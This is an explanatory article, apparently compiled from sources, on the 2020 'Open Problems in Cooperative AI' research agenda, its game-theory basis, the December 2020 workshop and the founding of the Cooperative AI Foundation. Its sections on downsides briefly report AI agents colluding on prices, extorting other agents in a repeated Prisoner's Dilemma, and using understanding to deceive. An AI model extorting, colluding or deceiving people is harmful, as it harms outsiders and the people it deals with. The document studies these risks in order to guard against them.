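# Open Problems in Cooperative AI and the Founding of the Cooperative AI Foundation, 2020 to 2021

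## AI research on cooperation before December 2020

Cooperative AI is a field of artificial intelligence (AI) research that aims to help people and machines find, and keep to, arrangements that leave all of them better off. Eight researchers, seven of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed the field in December 2020 in a long research agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). They called for machines with the skills that cooperation needs, tools that help people cooperate with each other, and a shared vocabulary for researchers who had been working on such problems in separate fields. The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in May 2021, with $15 million for work on these problems. According to a summary of the same title by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where lead author Allan Dafoe worked, the foundation resulted from the paper.

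"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argues from basic game theory that AI researchers had put too much of their effort into contests in which cooperation is impossible.

### Common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's outcome depends on what the others do. Games differ in how much the players' interests agree.

In a common-interest game, whatever is better for one player is better for all. For example, two drivers who meet on an unmarked road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and neither cares which. *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation* (Bruns and Kimmich, 2021) treats this as the simplest coordination problem.

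Zero-sum games are at the opposite extreme, with one player's gain always equal to the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins the other's coin if the sides match and loses their own if they differ. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the condition as R₁(a) = −R₂(a) for every combination of moves a, where R₁ and R₂ are the two players' rewards.

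Most situations in life are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, two players who both cooperate get 1 each, and two who both defect get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other player loses 0.5. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (1.5 against 1, or 0 against −0.5), so two self-interested players get 0 each when they could have had 1 each.

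That bad outcome is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and a game can have more than one. The two drivers have two equally good equilibria, both keeping left or both keeping right, and they crash if each has a different one in mind. Matching Pennies has a single equilibrium, in which each player randomly shows heads exactly half the time.

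Much of the AI research on cooperation used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward. An agent alone in its environment can learn how that environment responds and act accordingly. When other agents are present, its best action depends on what they do, and they may be learning too. A common approach is self-play, in which the agent trains against copies of itself, often older ones.

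### Why two-player contests came first

Many of AI research's most famous successes came in chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft, all of which are two-player zero-sum games. These games appeal to researchers partly because of their prestige as tests of human intellect and partly because of their mathematics, which Matching Pennies illustrates.

Suppose the player who wants a match shows heads with probability p. Their average gain is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, against an opponent who shows heads, and 1 − 2p against one who shows tails. One of these numbers is negative unless p is one half, so the strategy with the best worst case is to show heads half the time. This is also the equilibrium strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this result to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Linear programming finds the solution in a time that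 grows only moderately with the size of the payoff table. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that if such a game has several equilibria, each player can take their strategy from a different one and lose nothing. The two drivers, by contrast, need to choose the same equilibrium.

In a one-against-one contest, a program can prepare without knowing anything about its opponent and still have a guarantee about the worst possible outcome. Chess and Go are far too large to solve exactly, but programs can approximate the solution. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives these as the reasons research settled on such contests, and adds that simple forms of reinforcement learning often have theoretical guarantees in them.

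An agent trained through self-play can also do well against human opponents without knowing how people behave, because their mistakes help it. When the human is a partner, a mistake the agent did not plan for can ruin the result for both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent picks a branch where it expects to score 3 against a perfect opponent, but the human makes a mistake and the agent scores 7. In the cooperative tree, it picks a branch where both would score 8 if the partner played perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and both score 1, the worst result on the tree.

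An agent that becomes a champion at Go has learned nothing about cooperation, because no move in a two-player zero-sum game helps both sides. The techniques developed for such games can still be useful elsewhere. Dafoe and colleagues concede that research on poker produced counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program keeps shifting towards the moves it would have done better to choose, and that other researchers later used it in mixed-motive games.

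### Two pieces of evidence for an imbalance

Dafoe and colleagues used a map of the smallest possible games, by the game theorists Robinson and Goforth, to show how unusual pure conflict is. In these games, two players have two moves each, which makes four outcomes, and each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst. There are 24 possible rankings per player, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 games. Many differ only in the order in which the moves are listed, and merging those leaves 144 (*Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games*, 2024). In the overwhelming majority, the players have some interest in common.

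Each of the 24 rankings the first player can have has one exact opposite for the second player, and merging the duplicates leaves 6 games of pure conflict. By the same reasoning, the players have identical rankings in 6 games. The other 132 are mixed. Pure conflict is even rarer with a third player, since any two of the three will usually have something to gain by combining against the other.

This point concerns the range of possible games and does not show how often people face each one. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world too, but the map cannot establish that. The map also counts as mixed-motive some games that pose no cooperation problem, which Dafoe and colleagues define as a situation in which agents could be better off together but cannot easily get there. For example, two players may disagree only about which of the middling outcomes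 is better, while each one's best move leads to the outcome both like most. The map is still a useful corrective to the habit of treating chess as the model of all strategy, and it remains in use. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of four language models on all 144 games.

Dafoe and colleagues also examined what researchers cite. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent problems into common interest, mixed motives and conflict, then compared which categories different fields cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10 to 15% of citations to multi-agent work were to papers on conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

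The authors classified the papers by keyword rather than by reading them, and they call the result a rough proxy. A citation also counts towards conflict when a researcher cites a Go program only for its learning method, and better sorting would not change this. Even taken at face value, the figures place 85 to 90% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning outside the conflict group. They support the claim that the field leaned towards conflict more than its neighbours did, but not that it studied little else.

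### Older research on cooperating machines

Research on cooperation between machines was decades old by December 2020. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers simulated populations of simple agents to see what collective behaviour emerged. From the 1990s, they built systems for auctions, disaster response, resource management and automated negotiation, in a field called "distributed AI" and later "multi-agent systems".

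Dafoe and colleagues single out the computer scientist Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University as a forerunner, crediting her with arguing that the field should study mixed motives as well as pure common interest. Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, distinguishes agents that work towards the same goal from "self-motivated" agents that each pursue their own benefit. In her example of online trade, two software agents from the same firm share a goal, while a buying agent from one firm and a selling agent from another have different goals, even though both may profit from a deal. Designers therefore need different methods for the two cases.

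Kraus used such a method in one of her own projects, in which several information servers had to agree on which of them would store each new set of data. Each server had its own preferences about the allocation. They took turns proposing one, the others could accept it, reject it or leave the negotiation, and delay left all of them worse off. Kraus and her collaborators adapted a bargaining model from economics and proved that the servers had simple, stable strategies that led to efficient agreements without delay. Game theorists seldom asked where an agent's preferences come from or how much computation it takes to find a good strategy, so much of the work went into those questions. Kraus argued more broadly that AI researchers should borrow from game theory, physics, operations research and philosophy, and the 2020 agenda repeats the call for help from other disciplines.

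In *Cooperating with Machines* (2017), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues observed that AI's milestones had mostly been victories over people in zero-sum games, and that machines able to cooperate with people who do not share their preferences had received less attention. They tested 25 existing algorithms in repeated two-by-two games. Only one did well by every measure against other algorithms, and even that one did not reliably establish cooperation with people. The researchers then gave it a set of simple messages, such as proposals, threats and praise. In their final study, with 66 participants and three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the machine. Pairs of machines did better than pairs of people, largely because the machines did what they said they would and kept cooperating once it was working. Players could choose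 only from a fixed list of messages, which made the machine's task much easier than open conversation.

Despite this earlier work, Dafoe and colleagues proposed a new field. They argued that progress had been slow in places because the problems were so complex, and that machine learning could now take on problems that hand-written rules had not solved. They also thought the work was urgent because cooperation depends on conventions and precedents, and a society may get stuck with bad ones as it fills up with AI systems.

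### Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy

By 2019 some researchers in reinforcement learning had begun to study cooperation. Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, proposed the card game Hanabi as a challenge for AI. Two to five players build stacks of cards together and share one score. They can see everyone's cards except their own, and hints are scarce, so a player has to work out why a partner chose one hint over another. The game has poor equilibria that are hard to leave. For example, when players ignore hints, nobody has a reason to give informative ones, so nobody has a reason to start paying attention. The learning agents the team tested scored reasonably well with partners they had trained with, though generally below the best hand-coded programs. They were unreliable with unfamiliar partners.

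Carroll and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, found the same brittleness in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. Agents that had practised only with each other did very well together but far worse with a computer model of a human player. Agents that had practised with a similar model did much better, though the researchers had only about 16 recorded games per kitchen to split between the two models. The pattern was the same but weaker when the agents played with real people. Researchers still use the game as a test, and in *CooT* (2025) human participants played it with a series of AI partners.

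Hanabi and Overcooked are common-interest games, but in Diplomacy seven players fight over a map of Europe and only one can win outright. Hardly anyone gets far without allies. The game is zero-sum because the final scores add up to a constant, but two players can still gain together at the expense of the other five. Kraus had worked on Diplomacy programs in the 1980s. In June 2020, Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind reported the first successful use of reinforcement learning in the game, with agents that beat the previous best programs but remained fairly easy to exploit. That October, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) described a Facebook agent that averaged 26.6% of the points in anonymous games against people, where an average player gets 14.3%. It ranked 17th of 901 players on the website where it played. Its search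 method came from poker, and outside two-player zero-sum games the method is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

Both teams used the "no-press" version, which forbids messages. Their agents could support an ally's army but could not make promises or lie, though Dafoe and colleagues most wanted researchers to study problems of trust and commitment.

### The authors and their drafts

The agenda developed alongside this work, and some of the same people contributed to both. Edward Hughes co-wrote the Hanabi paper, and Thore Graepel and Yoram Bachrach co-wrote DeepMind's Diplomacy paper. When "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" said that the field seemed to be "naturally reorienting" towards cooperation, it was partly describing their own projects.

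Dafoe was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The other seven were at DeepMind: Hughes, Bachrach, Graepel, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, who also held a post at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Their review of earlier research focuses heavily on multi-agent work, which they attribute to most of the authors' backgrounds. They also cite a 2020 agenda from AI safety researchers that deals partly with cooperation.

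The first draft dates from August 2019, after the Hanabi paper and before the papers on Overcooked and Diplomacy. On 4 June 2020 the group began circulating a short statement of aims to possible co-organisers of a workshop planned for that December. The statement already listed the main skills machines would need to cooperate, with a warning that the same skills could be used for exclusion, collusion and coercion. The organisers published it on 1 September.

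## What "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" proposed

In the finished agenda, dated 15 December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues define the field broadly as AI research that tries to help people or machines improve their joint welfare. This includes a translation program that lets two strangers trade, a self-driving car that can negotiate a lane change, and a study of how groups vote.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" acknowledges that the field it proposes might look like a new label for several existing ones. It answers that a research field is a bet about which conversations will be productive, so defining one as the sum of others makes little sense. Its own bet was that researchers in AI, economics, biology and political science were missing useful conversations because they had no common goal, no shared theory and vocabulary, and few occasions to meet. It uses the name "Cooperative AI" because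 this states the purpose of the work, while "game theory" and "multi-agent AI" describe a subject or a method.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also aimed for a technically precise scope, so that the term "cooperative AI" would not blur into "aligned", "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI. This had limited success. In *Cooperative AI*, C Tilli (2024) listed six descriptions of the field, all of which use the agenda's own wording. After almost a year of working at the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli concluded that its researchers had not agreed on a single definition.

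Researchers can approach a cooperation problem from two perspectives. From the individual perspective, they try to help one agent achieve its goals among others, such as a car that has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. From the planner perspective, they try to raise the welfare of a whole population by changing its rules or incentives, perhaps by finding the congestion charge that leaves people best off. An agent's designer asks how others will respond to its moves, while a planner with a large population asks which equilibrium it will drift into and what could steer it elsewhere, which is more like a problem in statistical physics. The perspectives overlap because a good cooperator can often see what would help the whole group. Dafoe and colleagues cite Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, who argued that people working with the UN should "speak for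 the world" and not only for their own country.

### Four capabilities and their games

Most of the agenda deals with four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate them with small games between two players, Row and Column. Each game has a move that can lead to the good joint outcome. The table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

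| Game | Cooperative move | Both make it | Only Row | Only Column | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided assurance | Work on topic C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | Hunt stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | Swerve | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

**Understanding.** In the one-sided assurance game, two researchers each choose a topic. Column prefers topic C whatever Row does, while Row is happy with either topic as long as they work on it together. If Row knows what Column wants, both choose C and get 1. If Row is unsure and thinks Column will choose C with probability p, Row expects p − 0.1(1 − p) from topic C and 1 − p from the other topic, so C is better only if p is above 11/21, or about 52%. If Row wrongly picks the other topic, Row works alone and gets 0, while Column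 gets 0.5. Their interests don't conflict, and they fail only because Row doesn't know what Column prefers.

Finding out what others want is often hard. People may be unable to state their preferences fully, or may not be aware of them, and when interests conflict they have a reason to misstate them. Researchers have tried to infer preferences from behaviour, but the results are often of little use without strong prior assumptions. Dafoe and colleagues also ask how agents could move to a better equilibrium that nobody has tried, when they have experienced only their current one.

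More understanding does not always help players cooperate. Suppose two players know that their Prisoner's Dilemma will end after ten rounds, know that the other knows it, and so on. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth round, so neither has one in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who cannot reason that far back may keep cooperating.

**Communication.** In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare. Both know all the payoffs, but the game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an average payoff of p − 1.2(1 − p), while hunting hare always gives 0. Stag is the better choice only if p is above 6/11, or about 55%. Hunters who put the probability at 50% will both choose hare and get 0, when they could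 each have had 1. Talking solves the problem. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the listener's best reply is stag, which makes stag the best choice for the speaker too. The speaker has nothing to gain from lying, because a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other does.

Talk is less useful when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. One may announce that they will drive straight, but the other can pretend not to have heard.

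One open problem concerns the languages that machines invent. Researchers had trained agents to develop their own signals for a shared task, but these languages worked only between machines and usually lacked basic features of human language, such as building the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its parts. Another problem is how to make communication honest when the parties' interests only partly align. Dafoe and colleagues suggest AI mediators, and cryptographic methods that would let medical researchers analyse many patients' data while keeping the records private.

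**Commitment.** If Row can credibly commit to driving straight in Chicken, Column's best reply is to swerve, for a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0, and nobody crashes. But Column does worse than in an equilibrium of the game without commitment, where each driver swerves half the time and averages 0.75, even though they crash one time in four.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players already know everything relevant, and no announcement changes the fact that defecting gives a higher payoff. A binding conditional promise can lead to cooperation. Suppose Row can commit to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates. Column then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so Column cooperates. An unconditional promise would not work, because Column would defect and get 1.5.

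Conditional commitments are powerful but hard to make alone, and most of the ones people use are probably contracts or other arrangements that need several parties' consent. Dafoe and colleagues cite a compact between US states, in which each state commits to award its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same commitment. For machines, the agenda calls for languages for writing such contracts, with exact rules about what counts as keeping them, and for algorithms that find the best commitment for an agent to make. Hardware could also help, for example by making tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors that investigators could trust after an accident.

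Dafoe and colleagues use "institution" for anything from a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, to a norm that people enforce through disapproval, to a constitution. An institution can change the game that players face, and a simple way to do so is to have them play it repeatedly.

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever and value a payoff in the next round at a fraction d, the discount factor, of the same payoff now. Both cooperate until someone defects, then both defect forever. Constant cooperation is worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1 − d). Defecting brings 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when 1/(1 − d) ≥ 1.5, or d ≥ 1/3. The punishment is credible because a player facing permanent defection can do no better than defect too.

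The agenda's example is tit-for-tat, in which each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Dafoe and colleagues call it subgame-perfect, meaning that neither player would gain by departing from it after any earlier sequence of moves, including a mistake. With their payoffs, this is true only if the discount factor d is exactly 1/3. After a single defection, tit-for-tat makes the players take turns defecting, so the one about to retaliate can expect 1.5, then −0.5, then 1.5 again. Forgiving the defection yields 1 in every round. If d is above 1/3, forgiving gives a higher discounted total, so the threat to retaliate is not credible. If d is below 1/3, a player gains by defecting from the start. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the general condition and called this equilibrium "in a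 sense, accidental". Despite this error, the agenda's wider point holds, because permanent punishment supports cooperation at every discount factor from 1/3 up.

Dafoe and colleagues propose that people decide what an institution, such as a voting system or an auction, should achieve and let an AI system design it. Researchers had already used deep learning to design auctions. Rules designed this way might perform better but be harder to understand, and Dafoe and colleagues suspect that people value simple voting systems partly because it is clear how those systems work. They also ask whether the axioms theorists use to judge voting rules are still the right ones for groups that include machines.

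### The downsides the authors foresaw

A group that cooperates better can do more harm to outsiders. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another. Buyers or sellers can work together to rig an auction. Dafoe and colleagues also cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms may increase the risk of collusion between firms, even if they never communicate. Societies forbid some kinds of cooperation for this reason, such as sharing answers in an exam.

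The same skills can also be used for coercion, which "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" defines as getting something from someone through threats or force. A blackmailer, for example, needs to understand what the victim fears. Anyone who can make a credible promise can probably also make a credible threat, and Row's commitment in Chicken is arguably both a promise and a threat.

Another difficulty is that cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry. A contract works because each party accepts a penalty for breaking it, and the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Competition between groups has plausibly driven much of the cooperation within them. Making teams of agents compete might therefore be a good way to teach them to cooperate, but they would also learn to fight.

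### Are broad gains in cooperative skill beneficial?

Despite these concerns, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that large gains in cooperative competence usually do more good than harm if they are widely spread. They offer two theoretical arguments and a historical one.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" starts from the direct effect of cooperation, which by definition benefits those who cooperate. It treats any harm to outsiders as a side effect, which the direct benefits will plausibly outweigh if most people become better at cooperating. But the definition does not limit the size of that harm. Suppose sellers who could profitably charge 10 agree to charge 15. Customers who still buy each lose 5 to the sellers, but a customer willing to pay only 12 now buys nothing, and nobody gains what that customer loses. Buyers therefore lose more than sellers gain. The argument requires buyers to become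 better at organising too, and the paper accepts that the argument's strength depends on the social context.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" next argues that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay about evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. It considers this argument most convincing when coercion only transfers wealth. It extends the argument to destructive force by citing deterrence between nuclear powers, but that is one historical case, involving states that could strike back.

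The chess comparison assumes that both players train. In 2012, Press and Dyson showed that if only one player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma knows the right strategies, that player can enforce an unfair division of the rewards. An opponent who simply adapts to get a higher score does best to give in. Both findings are stated in their abstract, which is reproduced in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012).

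The agenda's payoffs can illustrate this extortion. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1.5. Suppose Row cooperates with probability 0.6 after Column has cooperated, and never after Column has defected. Each time Column cooperates, it loses 0.5 and gains an average of 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 in the next round, a net gain of 0.4. Row gains 1.5 and loses an average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, a net gain of 1.2. Column does best by always cooperating, even though it gets only a third of what Row gets. Their combined payoff then averages 1.6 per round, compared with 2 if both always cooperated, so the extortion reduces the total as well as giving Row a larger share.

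If both players use this strategy, each cooperates only some of the time after the other has cooperated, so cooperation dies out and both end up with 0. Similarly, two drivers in Chicken who both commit to going straight will crash.

Agents that keep learning can do better. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), an agent was trained to adapt to its opponents during play, then frozen while a new agent trained against it alone. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by forcing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating. This supports the cancelling argument for evenly matched learners, but also shows that one learner can exploit another that lacks the skill. An extortioner's advantage may not last. Press and Dyson's strategies could profit from recognising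 each other in an evolving population, but according to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012), opponents would soon evolve to counteract this.

Even equal gains can favour one side. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks in which both sides increase their investment. In both cases, the increase helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. They compare this to building a border wall, which does little if it covers half the border, because the attacker can go round it, but closes the gap if it is made twice as long. The paper, which Dafoe co-wrote the year before the agenda appeared, therefore gives a good reason to doubt the chess comparison.

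The hypothesis covers only widely spread gains, so none of this refutes it. But it offers little reassurance about a period in which a few companies or governments have much more capable agents than everyone else.

The historical argument is that large cooperative structures seem to have outdone small parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells joined into organisms, and tribes grew into cities and then states. This is evidence that cooperation helps groups survive and expand, but it doesn't show that their members or neighbours are better off. States are also better than tribes at waging war. If competition between groups drove these transitions, which the paper treats as plausible, an assessment of cooperation's benefits should also count the harm to the groups that lost.

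### Can researchers favour the safer skills?

Dafoe and colleagues suggested looking for capabilities that help cooperation more than coercion. Cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, may be one, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Contracts may be another, because they need the consent of everyone they bind, whereas a driver in the game of Chicken can commit to going straight without the other driver's consent.

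This idea soon became more central. At the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 online seminar, *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin warned that understanding others makes it easier to deceive them, and that the ability to commit to peace can also make threats credible. They argued that the foundation should focus on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoid those they considered "dangerously dual-use". They called this "differential progress" and said it would require rigorous ways to define and measure cooperative intelligence.

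Tilli put the objection more bluntly two years later. The agenda's list of capabilities first struck Tilli as dangerous, because agents also need understanding, communication and commitment to deceive, manipulate and extort. Tilli still thinks so, but argues that since others are developing these capabilities anyway, the field should study them and promote their beneficial uses, without treating it as its job to advance every one.

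That is a reasonable defence of studying the capabilities, but it is weaker for projects that make agents better at them, which could still speed up the harmful uses. The defence also assumes that researchers can separate the safer skills from the rest.

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) tried to make the game Diplomacy reward cooperation. Each winter, players score the number of supply centres they hold minus the number of military units they have. The game ends after a fixed number of years and nobody wins outright, so all seven players can do well by disarming. The researchers proved that, on a simplified board, stable agreements to disarm exist and everyone gains more if disarmament comes earlier. But early disarmament leaves time for someone to rearm and seize undefended centres, so the others must be able to punish that player together.

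When language models of the time, including GPT-4, played the game, they took fewer centres from each other than in ordinary Diplomacy. Most of the agents achieved high welfare by disarming together, but players designed to exploit them could do so easily. Making them less exploitable would probably mean teaching them to deter and punish. These are coercive skills, so the safer skills may not be enough on their own, even in a game built to reward peace.

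The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the matter as unsettled. In its call for grant proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, it asks for research on how far the beneficial capabilities can be developed selectively and on how unequal capabilities affect cooperation. It also asks applicants to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. An agent that can make threats but rarely does may be safer than its capabilities alone suggest.

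## The workshops, the Nature commentary and the new foundation

Dafoe and colleagues prepared the agenda for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop took place online on 12 December 2020, three days before the date on the finished paper. Over the next year, some of its organisers argued their case in a commentary in *Nature*, a Swiss funder pledged $15 million, and the new Cooperative AI Foundation made its first grants.

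### The workshop of December 2020

The workshop's description, *Cooperative AI*, lists nine organisers. Four of them, Dafoe, Graepel, Larson and Bachrach, had helped write the agenda. The other five were Sarit Kraus, Vincent Conitzer (a computer scientist then at Duke University), Gillian Hadfield (a legal scholar and economist at the University of Toronto), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic the following year.

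The NeurIPS programme had five keynote talks. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin spoke about agents that must work as a team without planning together beforehand. Kraus spoke about agents that collaborate with people, and William Isaac of DeepMind spoke about whether cooperation could make AI and society fairer. Hadfield drew on law, and James Fearon of Stanford University drew on political science.

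The organisers accepted 26 papers, including the Facebook team's paper on its Diplomacy agent, studies of bidding in bridge and voting in the Israeli parliament, and several papers on how machines can learn what people want. Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer wrote about how people who let agents play a game for them could improve the result without making anyone worse off. The four papers that won awards were about collaborating with others, helping them or learning from them. None focused on trust or commitment between parties with conflicting interests, the problems Dafoe and colleagues most wanted researchers to study.

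### Playing a game and designing one

Fearon divided the field's challenges into "game play" and "game design". A player takes the rules and payoffs as given and looks for a good strategy, while a designer changes the rules so that good strategies lead to better results. This division resembles the agenda's distinction between the individual and planner perspectives.

The agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate the difference. Defecting earns a player 0.5 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, and a cleverer player can't change that. If a designer adds a fine of 0.6 for defecting, cooperating becomes the better choice. Two sensible players then cooperate and never pay the fine, but someone must still be able to collect it.

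In her talk *The Normative Infrastructure of Cooperation*, Hadfield argued that people cooperate as extensively as they do because third parties enforce rules. In her view, individual preferences, incentives to coordinate, and promises or favours between two parties cannot explain human cooperation on their own. She described cooperation as something groups do and need shared infrastructure to sustain.

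A variation on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows why group size matters. Suppose that in each round a player meets one of N partners at random, and that a cheated partner defects at every later meeting but no one else retaliates. Cheating a partner raises the player's payoff by 0.5 at once and lowers it by 1 each time the two meet again, which happens in one round out of N on average. If players value the next round at a fraction d of the present one, cooperation is worthwhile only when d is at least N/(N + 2). This threshold is 1/3 with a single partner, as before, and rises to about 0.83 with ten partners and 0.98 with a hundred.

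If everyone defects against a known cheat, the cheat loses 1 in every later round and the threshold falls back to 1/3, however large the group. But the members must then hear about the offence, agree that it was one, and not mistake the punishers for cheats. Punishers lose nothing in this game, but in real life punishing often takes effort or invites revenge, so people may prefer to leave it to someone else, and punishment can become a cooperation problem too. Hadfield described the collective punishment of people who break a community's norms as the cooperative activity that "undergirds all others".

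Hadfield concluded that developers should build norms and their enforcement into the environments where they train agents. This is a useful corrective to the agenda's illustrations, which all have two players, although the agenda also covers norms and institutions. Machines may not need third parties as much as people do. If two agents could inspect each other's code or make tamper-proof commitments, they might manage some deals without an enforcer, but they would still need one when dealing with agents they could not inspect or bind.

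### The commentary in *Nature*

On 4 May 2021, six of the nine organisers (Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel) published a commentary in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they pointed out that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms interact with billions of people every day but have little understanding of them. They expected AI systems that interact rapidly with people and each other to become far more common on roads, in financial markets, and in communications and security. Systems that interact badly could disrupt personal and social relationships as well as fail at their tasks.

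The six authors thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of research on other kinds of AI. The case for a separate field depends heavily on this claim, because dedicated research would be much less necessary if general progress made machines good at cooperating anyway. They asked for more work on cooperative games and complex social settings, on norms and behaviour, and on social tools and infrastructure that promote cooperation. They also wanted AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians, anthropologists, economists and others who study cooperation.

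The evidence available in 2021 mostly supported this claim. In Overcooked, for example, agents that played very well with each other did much worse with people. Results from language models have since weakened the claim. GPT-4 and other models mostly managed to disarm together in Welfare Diplomacy, although nobody had trained GPT-4 for the game. Some cooperative skill had therefore come from general training, although the models were easy to exploit.

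Making language-model agents cooperate better is not easy, even with dedicated work. In 2024 the foundation ran a contest to build agents that cooperate better in text-based scenarios. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), 197 participants made 878 submissions, and 15 did better than the best baseline agent.

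### The foundation and its trustees

The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). On its launch page, CAIF described itself as a "forthcoming charitable entity" with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss nonprofit. Its mission was to support research that would make advanced AI systems better at cooperating, for the benefit of all humanity.

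The Cooperative AI Foundation now defines "cooperative intelligence" as the skills needed to promote cooperation between people, machines or organisations, and adds that researchers still have to work out exactly what these skills are. It prioritises improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or more that would be unlikely without its support. A problem that several research groups are already competing to solve is therefore a poor candidate for a grant, even if the answer would be important.

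The launch page named five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of CERR. All except Donnelly had organised the workshop. All five took up their posts, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) describes them as the "five founding trustees" who still led the organisation. They received no pay.

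The founders set up CAIF as a company on 30 June 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. It became a registered charity on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* page.

The board stayed the same until Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025. In May, Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the board. Donnelly resigned on 6 June. Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at the foundation's main funder, became a trustee the same day, so the board kept a link to the funder. Graepel joined in October. OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation* page no longer lists Horvitz as a trustee, but CAIF's own website does.

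The $15 million arrived in stages. The table combines figures from the two trustees' reports with earlier accounts from the Cooperative AI Foundation (2022).

| Period | Grants CAIF received | Grants CAIF made | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2022 | £413,991 | £241,779 | £292,021 |
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,939 | £12,750 | £91,509 |
| 2023 | £1,948,409 | £1,811,577 | £2,345,257 |
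| 2024 | £2,360,012 | £1,028,238 | £1,731,887 |

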